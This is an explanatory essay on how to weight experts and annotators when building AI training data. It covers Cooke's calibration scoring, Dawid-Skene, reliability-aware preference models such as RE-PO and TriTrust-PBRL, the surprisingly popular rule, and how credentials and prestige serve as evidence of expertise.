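Ana has the highest calibration score possible on ten questions, which is below a perfect score because ten answers can't divide exactly into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Ben is twice as informative as Ana but gets only a quarter of her weight. Carla would have received less than 1% of the weight even without the cut-off, because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores usually differ by factors of two or three.

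The analyst can choose the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast its best score on the known-answer questions. Pooling means averaging the experts' whole probability distributions, which is safer than averaging their three numbers. If one expert is confident that the answer lies between 0 and 1 and another that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends of their ranges produces a confident forecast of 5 to 6, which both experts think is wrong. On the beef question, the experts' middle values averaged 533, while the middle values of the pooled distributions were close to the true answer of 200 with either equal or performance weights.

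The calibration score is better at catching bad experts than at ranking good ones. Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts whose answers to ten questions differ only in four middle values, which one expert gets exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true value that equals the middle value is counted in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into such gaps and treat any score above about 0.05 as good. But the weights are proportional to the raw score, so if the two experts had similar information scores, the one with four exact estimates would get about half as much weight as the other.

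### Testing the weights on held-back questions

Most experts do badly on these tests. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. These experts were answering questions from their own fields, so a developer can't assume that an expert's stated confidence is reliable.

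It is harder to establish whether weighting experts by performance helps. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. Performance weights scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 32 of them, and their typical score was 3.4 times as high. In 12 studies, a version of performance weighting that adjusts the weights for each question relied on a single expert.

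Those comparisons are *in-sample*. The analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which gives the weights an advantage. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and tried a fairer test on 14 of the older studies. He removed one question, calculated the weights from the rest, used them to forecast the missing answer, and repeated this for every question. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance. Other researchers later applied the same procedure to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

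Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and Colson and Cooke repeat his example. One expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second and raises the pooled forecast for heads to 68%. The test then scores that forecast on the removed tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse. Over ten tosses, these forecasts give the results about a hundredth of the probability that 50% forecasts would.

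The bias accounts for only part of the loss. Suppose the coin is fair and the analyst uses the 68% forecast on ten new tosses, five of which land heads. That forecast gives the results about half the probability that a 50% forecast would. So Clemen's test greatly exaggerates the damage in this example, but weights based on a handful of questions still do some damage because they fit noise.

Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging the results over every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage shrank from 3.4 times to 1.4 times. In one study, performance weights beat equal weights in-sample but scored less than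 half as well as equal weights on the held-back questions.

Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42. They did better because their forecasts were much more informative, even though their average calibration score on held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The better choice depends on the use. An engineer choosing between two designs may need the narrower range, while someone deciding how high to build a flood wall may care more that the range is well calibrated.

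Clemen had suggested checking how close each method's middle value came to the truth, which the weights don't directly reward. Eggstaff and colleagues did this with the older studies and found that performance weights came closer in 74% of 75 million held-back forecasts. Those forecasts reuse the same questions in different combinations, so they are weaker evidence than their number implies, but the result does suggest that the gain isn't just a product of Cooke's scoring formula.

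Performance weights do best when the panel includes a strong expert. Across the 49 studies, their typical advantage on held-back questions was a factor of 2.0 when all the weight went to the best expert, and 1.4 otherwise. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and other ecologists also applied the method to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that performance weights can improve pooled judgements, but that the improvement can't be guaranteed in advance.

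The best evidence that accuracy is stable comes from a shuffling test. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts could be due to luck, such as a distracting phone call during one question. If they were, randomly swapping answers among a panel's members should produce panels much like the real ones. Instead, the real panels had more accurate top experts and wider differences between experts than the shuffled ones, and the odds against this happening by chance were at least a million to one. Experts who do well on some questions therefore tend to do well on others in the same session, but the test doesn't show whether they would still do well a year later.

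### Known-answer questions in annotation

Annotation projects often use a simpler version of these tests. The organiser mixes known-answer questions in with the ordinary work, preferably so that annotators can't tell which is which, and records how many each annotator gets right. The organiser can then drop the worst annotators or weight votes by the log formula.

Weighting sources by their track record works well for labelling photographs, because a picture of a cat has a correct label. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference comparisons usually have no correct answer. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT used the researchers' own labels as the answers instead, so it measured how closely people agreed with the researchers.

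Liu and colleagues calculated how many comparisons an expert would need to check to tell whether an annotator is paying attention. In their model, an annotator judges some fraction of comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. On the careful ones, the annotator chooses as a random member of the population would, so if 60% of people prefer answer A, the annotator picks A 60% of the time.

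Suppose 60% of the public finds a joke offensive. If the expert's preferences follow the same split, a fully careful annotator will agree with the expert only 52% of the time. Someone picking at random will agree 50% of the time, so comparing annotators with the expert barely helps to identify careless ones. If 95% of people prefer answer A, a careful annotator will agree with the expert about 90% of the time and someone picking at random will still agree about 50% of the time, so a careless annotator is soon easy to identify.

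Real datasets contain many close calls. On three of the four that Liu and colleagues studied, separating good work from bad with reasonable confidence would take between 100 and 500 checks per annotator, even if the checker knew how the whole population would split on every comparison. An annotator who labels 1,000 comparisons a week would need a few hundred of them checked. A company that could afford that many expert judgements could have the experts do the labelling instead.

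If a developer has too few clear cases to test annotators with, it can make some. It could take a good answer about a drug, change the dose to a dangerous one, and ask annotators which version is better. But the comparisons that best reveal carelessness are those nearly everybody agrees on, so passing them is weak evidence of expertise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a reward model, reports comparisons that people without expertise in the subject could not easily settle. An attentive annotator could pass every obvious check and still be guessing on those.

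Like Ghafouri and colleagues, Liu and colleagues suggest giving annotators some comparisons twice. In their model, a fully careful annotator who wavers a little might repeat the same choice 95% of the time, while one who guesses on a fifth of the items might repeat it 86% of the time. That gap is large enough to detect with far fewer checks, and it doesn't depend on how other people would vote.

Consistency checks miss people who are careless in a consistent way. For example, an annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer will pass a check that repeats questions unless the developer swaps the answers' positions the second time.

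Developers can also tie pay to these scores. Liu and colleagues compared two contracts in theory, a fixed bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises steadily with the measured score. Neither works as well as paying for quality the developer could observe directly, but the shortfall shrinks as the developer checks more items. Quadrupling the checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with the bonus. The bonus does better in models where annotators can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, but real annotators can be slightly more or less careful, which favours steadily rising pay.

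Paying annotators by their score also changes what they try to do. Hemming and colleagues explain that a good scoring rule makes reporting what you really believe the best strategy. If annotators are rewarded for matching the developer's answers, those who think the developer is wrong do better by not reporting what they believe.

### Questions that nobody can answer yet

A developer may want a model to help with questions nobody can answer yet, such as whether an untested drug combination is safe. The developer can't score its sources on those questions, so it has to test the sources on questions with known answers and hope the results carry over.

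Cooke's studies face the same difficulty. Analysts consult experts because nobody has the answer, and Colson and Cooke note that the answers to the main questions rarely become available later. Their cross-validation used experts' performance on some questions with known answers to predict their performance on others. This supports the premise that accuracy is stable, but it can't show that the test questions resembled the ones the analysts cared about.

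Analysts try to choose close substitutes. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had spread to another species of oyster. There were no data on that pairing, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and a different parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. Changing the form of the question can matter too. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

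Known-answer questions may also favour the wrong kind of knowledge. The easiest ones to collect come from textbooks, and an expert can answer those from memory. Suppose a chemist gets 95% of textbook questions right but only 55% of questions about reactions that nobody has tried. Based on the textbook questions, the log formula gives her a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote seven people who are each right 60% of the time about untried reactions. Her accuracy on those reactions justifies a weight of only 0.20. The developer would be giving her about fifteen times too much influence on the questions where it most needed help, and adding more textbook questions would not reveal the mistake.

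Asking for predictions avoids the memory problem. The reef experts forecast what future monitoring would find, such as the amount of coral bleaching in the next survey of a particular reef, and the researchers scored their forecasts when the results arrived. A developer could do the same with clinical trials or unpublished experiments, and revise the weights it gives its sources once the results are in. But a model trained before then would have learned from the old weights, and some questions would take decades to resolve.

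Some questions, such as how blunt a doctor should be, will never have an answer that could be used to score a source's past judgments. A survey can check how well an annotator predicts other people's reactions, but a good record of such predictions doesn't show that the annotator is good at deciding how the model should behave.

If a developer has leading experts write the missing answers and treats those answers as correct, it then needs a way to assess the experts, as Liu and colleagues point out.

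## Estimating reliability from agreement

Without an answer key, a developer can still compare annotators' answers. Two people who know a subject will usually agree because both arrive at the right answer, while two people who are guessing agree only by luck. If annotators make mistakes independently, the developer can estimate each one's accuracy from how often each pair agrees.

For yes-or-no questions the arithmetic is short. Call the gap between an annotator's accuracy and 50% her edge, so someone who is right 90% of the time has an edge of 0.4. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

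1/2 + 2 × (one annotator's edge) × (the other's edge)

Suppose Asha, Luis and Mei are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Asha and Luis will agree on 74% of questions, Asha and Mei on 58%, and Luis and Mei on 56%. A developer who sees only these agreement rates can work out each person's accuracy from them. Subtracting 50% from each rate leaves 0.24, 0.08 and 0.06. The square of Asha's edge over 50% is (0.24 × 0.08) ÷ (2 × 0.06), or 0.16, so her edge is 0.4 and her accuracy is 90%.

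But 0.16 also has a negative square root. If the three were right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, they would agree exactly as often. The developer can't tell from agreement alone whether Asha is very good or very bad.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Real annotators skip items and choose among more than two labels, so developers need a more general procedure. Most use some version of the one Dawid and Skene published in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). In their example, five anaesthetists had rated 45 patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic, and there was no record of the correct ratings. The method estimates the true labels, scores each annotator against those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats until the results barely change.

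Here Asha, Luis and Mei label five chatbot answers about medicines. The last two columns give the most probable label after each round.

| Answer | Asha | Luis | Mei | First guess | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe, 98% | safe, 93% |
| 2 | dangerous | dangerous | doubtful | dangerous | dangerous, 93% | dangerous, 88% |
| 3 | doubtful | safe | doubtful | doubtful | doubtful, 80% | doubtful, 69% |
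| 4 | safe | safe | dangerous | safe | safe, 93% | safe, 88% |
| 5 | dangerous | safe | doubtful | (tie) | dangerous, 63% | dangerous, 57% |

The first guess for each answer is the majority label. Answer 5 has no majority, so it has no guess yet. On the other four answers, Asha matches the guess four times, Luis three times and Mei twice. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each person's record, as with known-answer tests, gives estimated accuracies of 5/6 for Asha, 4/6 for Luis and 3/6 for Mei.

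If an annotator who errs is equally likely to pick either wrong label, her vote multiplies the odds of the label she chose by 2p/(1 − p), where p is her accuracy. This factor is 10 for Asha, 4 for Luis and 2 for Mei. On answer 5, the odds are 10 to 4 to 2, so "dangerous" has a probability of 10/16, or 63%. On answer 3, Asha and Mei give "doubtful" 10 × 2 = 20, against 4 for "safe" and 1 for "dangerous", which nobody chose, so "doubtful" has a probability of 20/25, or 80%.

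In round 2, the method scores the annotators against these probabilities. Asha gets 0.98 points for answer 1, 0.93 for answer 2 and so on, totaling 4.26 out of 5. Luis gets 3.25 and Mei 1.99. Their multipliers fall to about 6.1, 3.1 and 1.5, and the probability that answer 5 is dangerous falls to 57%.

The estimates are now less certain because they account for possible errors in the round 1 labels. If the developer had treated those labels as settled, Asha would have scored five out of five and the probability for answer 5 would have risen to 74%, without any new evidence. Using probabilities reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it, since each annotator still influences the answers used to score her. The problem shrinks as the number of annotators per item grows.

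For each true label, the full method estimates how often an annotator gives each possible label. This can show, for example, that she calls dangerous answers "doubtful" but rarely makes other mistakes. The method also estimates how common each true label is. Each round's estimates make the observed votes at least as probable as the previous round's did, but the method can converge on estimates that are not the best available.

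### A reliability parameter for preference comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model, as reward models normally use it, treats every annotator alike. A small change gives each annotator a *reliability parameter*, a:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = sigmoid(a × (score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B, the predictions are as follows.

| a | Chance of choosing A | Kind of annotator |
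|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | Follows the scores |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | Follows them loosely |
| 0 | 0.50 | Guesses |
| −1 | 0.12 | Usually picks the worse answer |

Training adjusts the scores and the annotators' parameters together. If Luis usually votes for the higher-scoring answer, a larger value of his parameter, a, makes his votes more probable, so training increases it. The parameter also multiplies the effect of his votes on the scores. When a is zero, his votes have no effect, and when it is negative, his vote for B raises A's score.

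Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, uses a different formula. It assumes that an annotator forms a preference in the ordinary way, then reports it correctly with probability q and otherwise reverses it. With a score gap of 2, an annotator with q = 0.8 chooses the better answer 73% of the time, the same as one with a = 0.5. With a gap of 6, the annotator with q = 0.8 chooses it 80% of the time, and the one with a = 0.5 chooses it 95% of the time. The parameter a therefore suits people who miss fine distinctions, and q suits people who sometimes click without reading. A developer could find out which kind of annotators it has by checking whether they still make mistakes on obvious cases.

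Neither formula needs two people to judge the same pair of answers. The reward model generalises from one pair to another, so training in effect compares each annotator's votes with predictions learned from everyone else's. This is useful because many datasets have only one vote per comparison, but the estimates are less certain. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that if shared comparisons link all the annotators, unlimited votes would determine the scores and the parameters, apart from their scale, starting point and sign. The proof does not cover annotators who each judge a separate set of comparisons.

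### Tests on real annotators

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula with q. For each vote, it combines the annotator's estimated reliability with the model's current estimate of which answer is better. Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a 30% chance of being better. The vote then has a 79% chance of being correct if the annotator's reliability is 90%, and a 39% chance if it is 60%. Training moves the model's 30% towards the new figure, so the less reliable annotator's vote changes the model much less. An annotator's new reliability estimate is the average of these chances over all her votes.

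The team tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons by 227 people. It trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It then evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, RE-PO raised the win rate of Llama 3 8B from 36.7% to 41.1% and that of Mistral 7B from 28.8% to 31.8%. Results were similar with a second AI judge.

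These gains may have little to do with telling the 227 people apart. Cao and colleagues' main experiments used data that did not identify annotators, so they treated all the votes as one person's. RE-PO could then only pick out doubtful votes, but it still produced gains of up to 7 points. The MultiPref test compared RE-PO with ordinary DPO, so it can't show how much of the gain came from telling people apart. The gain also depended on the starting value for reliability. For Mistral, a starting value of 0.9 produced the 7-point gain, while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 produced gains of 2 to 3 points.

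The team also did not check the 227 estimates against known accuracy. It tested RE-PO's accuracy at estimating reliability only on simulated annotators, which it created by treating GPT-4o's labels as correct and adding errors to copies of a dataset. The estimates closely followed the true values, but the simulated errors were random, unlike those of real annotators.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) draws on Dawid and Skene. Its method sorts the votes on each comparison into A, B or a tie, and estimates the true preference before training begins. It drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, a unanimous vote by five equally reliable annotators scores 1, a four-to-one vote 0.28 and a three-to-two vote 0.03. The method then rescales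 the scores so that an evenly split comparison still keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

On MultiPref, this raised the length-corrected win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, the rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Across two datasets, two models, three training methods and three measures, 32 of 36 results improved, 15 of them statistically significantly, and four got worse. The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. In one case, ordinary training had cut a model's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and the new method brought it back only to 25.6%.

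Most of the improvement came from estimating the true preferences. When Huang and colleagues used the consensus weights without these estimates, the results were about the same as with ordinary DPO. Part of the benefit may come from dropping close comparisons, since the share of MultiPref comparisons that counted as ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%. Dropping the comparisons that annotators had marked as least certain gave about half the improvement on Arena-Hard, but much less of it on AlpacaEval 2.

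The second dataset, HelpSteer2, is weaker evidence about people because it doesn't identify its annotators. The team used each vote's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity, so "annotator 3" means whoever's vote was listed third.

The two methods also give the same 227 MultiPref annotators very different reliability scores. RE-PO scores most of them close to 1, while Huang and colleagues' scores average 0.65. The scales differ, partly because only Huang and colleagues' method counts ties, but a developer who read either score as a percentage of correct answers could be badly misled.

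Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply the idea to questions with a fixed set of answers. Their method learns one number, b, for each annotator, with no known answers:

P(label) = b × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − b) / K

K is the number of options. An annotator with b = 1 answers as the model would, and one with b = 0 guesses at random.

The team tested REALM on real crowd labels for four collections of text. In one, workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. When each comment had one label, REALM raised a model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. When the model could use every label, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid-Skene, 84.9% for majority vote and 96.3% for training on the correct answers. The crowd was partly artificial, though, because the team kept only the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct answers and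 the 150 who agreed least. REALM made almost no difference on a collection labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

To see whether b measures reliability, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators with known accuracy. On four sets of questions with three or more options, REALM gave annotators who were right 90% of the time a b between 0.81 and 0.99. On PIQA, a set with two options, it gave an equally accurate annotator only 0.28. With two options, a guesser is right half the time, so each label contains less information about who is guessing. REALM still ranked the annotators correctly, since the two bad ones got zero, but the result depended on how fast the team let b change. The model got 41% of PIQA questions right at the slowest setting and 66% at a faster one. Without an answer key, a developer would struggle to choose between these settings. This weakness matters for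 reward models because a preference comparison also has two options.

### From agreement to reliability

All these methods infer that annotators who agree with the consensus are more often right. The inference needs three premises:

1. Each question has one right answer.
2. Most annotators are better than chance, or at least the reliable ones outnumber those who are systematically wrong.
3. Annotators make their errors independently, so one person's mistake on a question doesn't make the same mistake by another person more likely.

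The first premise fails when disagreement reflects people's values. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Nobody has made a mistake, but the minority disagrees with the consensus every time. A method that allows negative parameters would count each vote for a long answer as a vote for the short one. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and not meant to force a single correct answer. Their formula still assigns each comparison one true label and lowers the reliability estimate of annotators who disagree with it.

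### When annotators are systematically wrong

The second premise deals with the two square roots. In the preference formula, the same ambiguity appears as a choice of sign. If answer A scores 2 points more than B and Asha's parameter is 1, she chooses A 88% of the time. She does the same if A scores 2 points less and her parameter is −1, because the two minus signs cancel. Reversing every score and every parameter leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, so collecting more votes can't show which version is true. A model trained on the reversed scores would learn to give the worst answers it could.

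Hosseini and colleagues built TriTrust-PBRL to make use of hostile annotators while avoiding that outcome. It starts with every score at zero and the same trust parameter for every annotator, so the first adjustment is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and the majority sets the direction of the scores. Reliable annotators' trust parameters then rise, guessers' move towards zero, and hostile annotators' become negative, which reverses their votes.

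The team tested TriTrust-PBRL on simulated robots that learn from simulated experts' comparisons of two movements. When one expert in four was hostile, a robot trained with this method learned to push an object into a hole about 85% of the time, close to the 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. A standard method that weights all experts equally hardly ever succeeded. A hostile expert can even be more useful than one who guesses. In a walking task with two reliable experts, three guessers and only 500 comparisons, replacing one guesser with a hostile expert raised the score from 263 to 533. But the hostile expert must be consistent, because the system mostly learned to ignore one that reversed only some of its answers.

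In a simpler simulation without robots, the result depended heavily on which experts were in the majority. With three reliable experts and one hostile one, the system found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three hostile ones, it found the wrong direction in all 200. The team also tried every mixture of ten reliable, hostile and guessing experts. The system was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered hostile ones, but not much better than chance when the numbers were equal. The result also depended on the starting scores. When these were large random values, the system found the right direction in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable experts out of four.

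Every expert in these tests was simulated, and it is unclear how often real annotators are systematically wrong, though some may be. Among the 4,048 workers who labelled Wikipedia comments as attacks or not, the lowest agreement with the correct answers was 9%, but a very low score can also occur by chance when a worker has labelled only a few comments. An annotator who had read the scale backwards would look the same as a hostile one, and reversing her votes would be the right response.

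Dawid-Skene fails in the same way when most annotators are bad. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, on science questions with four options. A model trained on Dawid-Skene's labels got 19% right, below the 25% expected from guessing, while REALM got 57%. REALM probably did better because it fine-tunes a language model that can already answer some science questions, so the model tends to agree with the annotator who is usually right. A pretrained model can thus help to identify which annotators are reliable, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the annotators.

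### Nine laypeople and a specialist

Shared mistakes are the hardest problem for these methods. Suppose a specialist and nine laypeople answer 100 yes-or-no questions about medicine. The specialist gets all 100 right. On 90 of the questions, the laypeople are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The other ten questions depend on misconceptions that all nine laypeople share, such as the belief that antibiotics kill viruses.

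Even if Dawid-Skene found the right answer to all 90 ordinary questions, it would choose the laypeople's wrong answer on the other ten. It would score the specialist as right on 90 questions and each layperson as right on about 73, when the true figures are 100 and 63. Using the log weights from the previous section, with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer added to each person's record, the specialist's vote has a weight of 2.11 and each layperson's has 0.97, or 8.75 for all nine laypeople together. On each of the ten questions, the laypeople's answer is therefore favored by odds of more than 700 to one, even though the specialist has the best estimated record on the panel.

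If more than half the questions involved misconceptions, she would look less reliable than someone guessing, and the method would give her vote a negative weight.

The calculation goes wrong by treating the nine votes as nine separate pieces of evidence. If nine people with an accuracy of 63% made their mistakes independently, all nine would be wrong on about one question in 7,700. The method therefore treats a unanimous answer as nearly certain. But if the nine people have picked up the same false belief, their agreement provides little more evidence than one person's answer.

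Training a reward model on the votes doesn't remove the problem, because the model learns the misconception from the nine laypeople and then treats the specialist's vote as a probable mistake. It may already have learned the same misconception from web pages during pretraining.

### Adding a few known answers

A developer could include the misconceptions among its known-answer questions. If it knew the answers to all 100, it would give the specialist a weight of 4.62 and each layperson 0.52. The nine laypeople would still narrowly outvote her, 4.69 to 4.62, because the formula assumes that their errors are independent.

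But the developer would also see from the known answers that all nine laypeople had missed the same ten questions. It could then count them as one or two votes on questions of that kind, and the specialist would easily outvote them. To do this, it has to suspect the misconception in advance and get the right answer from somewhere. It is much easier to tell whether someone is mostly right or mostly wrong, since a handful of known answers is enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 10%.

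Developers can't ask a chatbot's users questions with known answers, because users choose their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. An attentive user might choose the stronger model's answer about 70% of the time, while a careless user would choose it about 50% of the time.

This method's results can also be ambiguous. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be reading every answer, with the stronger model better only 60% of the time. Or the stronger model could always be better, and the user could be reading a fifth of the answers and guessing on the rest. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to find out how often the stronger model wins. The method also assumes that attentive users would prefer the stronger model equally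 often, so it would underrate a careful user who likes the weaker model's plainer style.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to find a knowledgeable minority without knowing any correct answers. They asked people for their own answer and for the percentage of others they thought would give each answer. Their rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

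One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes, but people predict on average that 75% will. Then 35% say no, more than the 25% predicted, so the rule picks "no".

The rule works because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that others will get it wrong, while people who think it's Philadelphia have no reason to expect much disagreement. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it weren't. People who aren't certain which is true should predict a yes vote between 65% and 90%. If the actual yes vote is below the average prediction, Philadelphia is not the capital. Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the right answer to a yes-or-no question if people share the same background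 beliefs and draw the correct conclusions from what they know.

The rule was tested on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals' and laypeople's estimates of artwork prices. Across 490 items, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote, which still left most of the errors in place. The result is better evidence than a simulation because real people were answering questions with known answers.

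The rule can narrowly favor the specialist's answer. On the question about antibiotics and viruses, nine of the ten panel members say yes. If the laypeople expect 95% to say yes and the specialist expects 90%, the average prediction is 94.5%. The actual vote is 90%, which is lower than predicted, so the rule picks "no", the specialist's answer. If the laypeople expect only 85% to say yes, the average is 85.5% and the rule picks the misconception. With a panel this small, the result depends on how far the laypeople overestimate agreement. The rule also depends on at least one panel member knowing the answer.

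The rule also picks answers without giving weights to people. A developer could score annotators against the rule's answers instead of the majority's, which would give the specialist the credit she deserves. But the developer would have to keep those answers fixed, because after another round of Dawid-Skene the nine laypeople would outvote her again, by 4.69 to 4.62.

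## Credentials and prestige

The specialist lost to nine laypeople because the developer had only the votes to go on. If it had known that she held a medical degree, it would have had a reason to believe her that didn't depend on the votes.

An institution usually grants a credential once, after training and an examination, while prestige comes from other people, who can take it back. A source can have one without the other, as when a health influencer has two million followers but no medical licence. A developer who gives a source more weight because of either one is relying on someone else having judged that source well.

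### A novice with two experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice faced with two experts who disagree on a subject she can't judge herself. One cardiologist might tell her to take a drug while another tells her not to, and both might give reasons that rest on claims she can't check. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence she could still use.

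| Evidence | What the novice can do with it | Where it lets her down |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See who answers objections and who dodges them | The better debater may know less |
| Agreement from other experts | Count how many take each side | They may all be repeating one person |
| Appraisals by people qualified to judge, including credentials | Look up degrees, licences and posts | She has to trust whoever did the appraising |
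| Interests and biases | Find out who pays each expert | Both may have something to gain, or the whole field may share a bias |
| Track record | Check past claims that have since come true or false | Many claims never become checkable |

Goldman uses the example of a guru with devoted followers to show that agreement doesn't always add evidence. If the followers would repeat the guru's opinion whether or not it was true, a novice gains no new evidence from hearing them repeat it, however many of them do. The example of the nine laypeople has the same problem.

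He is more hopeful about track records than one might expect, given that the novice doesn't understand the subject. She can't follow an astronomer's calculation of when the next eclipse will happen, but she can see whether it happens when the astronomer predicted.

Relying on credentials leads to a regress. A novice trusts a pharmacist because a licensing board passed her, but the board's examiners are pharmacists whom an earlier board passed, and trust in them rests on more credentials. Astrologers can also examine and certify one another, so a chain of credentials does not by itself establish expertise.

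When experts certify new experts, the credential is worth something if outsiders can check results at some point in the chain. Passengers can tell whether pilots land safely, so if experienced pilots train and examine new ones, a pilot's licence is some evidence of skill. This suggests that credentials should be most reliable in fields where mistakes come to light, and least reliable where practitioners rarely learn that they were wrong. A developer choosing annotators should probably care more about whether a field's mistakes come to light than about how long the degree took.

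### Why people copy the much-copied

The standard theory of prestige comes from Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001). People differ in skill, so a learner gains by copying the most skilled person available. That person has no particular reason to put up with learners, so the learners offer respect, favours and attention in return. Newcomers can see who receives this deference, and they go to whoever has the biggest following instead of judging skill themselves. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige from dominance, which people gain by force or by controlling resources.

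If the theory is right, people should follow prestige only when they can't see success directly, and only when the prestige came from success. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions with an online quiz.

The quiz had 100 two-option questions on geography, art history, recognising languages and guessing which of two things weighs more. Players took it in groups of up to ten. On any question they could answer themselves or press "Ask Someone Else" and take another player's answer, which earned them a point if it was right. The team measured a player's prestige by how many times others had copied them in the first 40 questions. These counts were real, which makes this a better test than most.

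The groups differed in what players saw when they asked for help. The last column converts the team's estimates into percentages, with 89% intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Shown in the first 40 questions | Choice of information in the last 60 | Chance of choosing copy counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random ID numbers | ID numbers or copy counts | 83% (45–97%) |
| Prestige | Scores so far | ID numbers or copy counts | 96% (79–99%) |
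| Success | Scores so far | First-round scores or copy counts | 3% (0.4–14%) |

Players used scores when they could see them, and copy counts when only earlier copiers had seen the scores. After choosing scores, they picked the top scorer about 94% of the time, and after choosing copy counts, they picked the most-copied player about 98% of the time.

In the control condition, copy counts carried no information, because the first copiers had chosen between random numbers. The theory predicts that players won't prefer such counts, and Brand and colleagues found no clear evidence that they did. But the interval runs from a slight dislike of the counts to an almost universal preference for them, so the experiment can't rule out that people follow popularity even when it is uninformative. An earlier experiment by Atkisson and others, which the team discusses, suggests that they might. Its participants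 relied on made-up figures for how long others had looked at each person's design as often as they relied on real scores, although the experiment's setup may have trained them to.

Players gained little from this. Average scores were 69.7% in the prestige condition, 69.5% in the success condition and 66.9% in the control, and the differences could be due to chance. One reason is that players asked for help on at most 15% of later questions. Players who copied more did score higher where scores had been visible. The three best players in the study, all above 90%, happened to be in the control groups, where the others could not identify them and copied them only two, three and five times.

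For a developer, the important detail is what the first copiers could see. A copy count is useful if it records choices by people who had evidence of quality, and useless if it records choices by people who didn't. The K2-V2 team's counts of duplicated web pages were closer to the useless kind at the top end, since websites copy disclaimers for reasons that have nothing to do with merit. (Links and votes raise the same question for web pages generally.)

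### How deference drifts away from competence

Even when the first copiers can see success, a following can grow around the wrong person. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, work out how often. In their model, people choose a role model one after another, and the chance that the next person picks a given role model is proportional to

α × (that role model's success score) + (1 − α) × (number of people who have already picked them)

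When α is 1, only success matters. As α falls, the existing following matters more.

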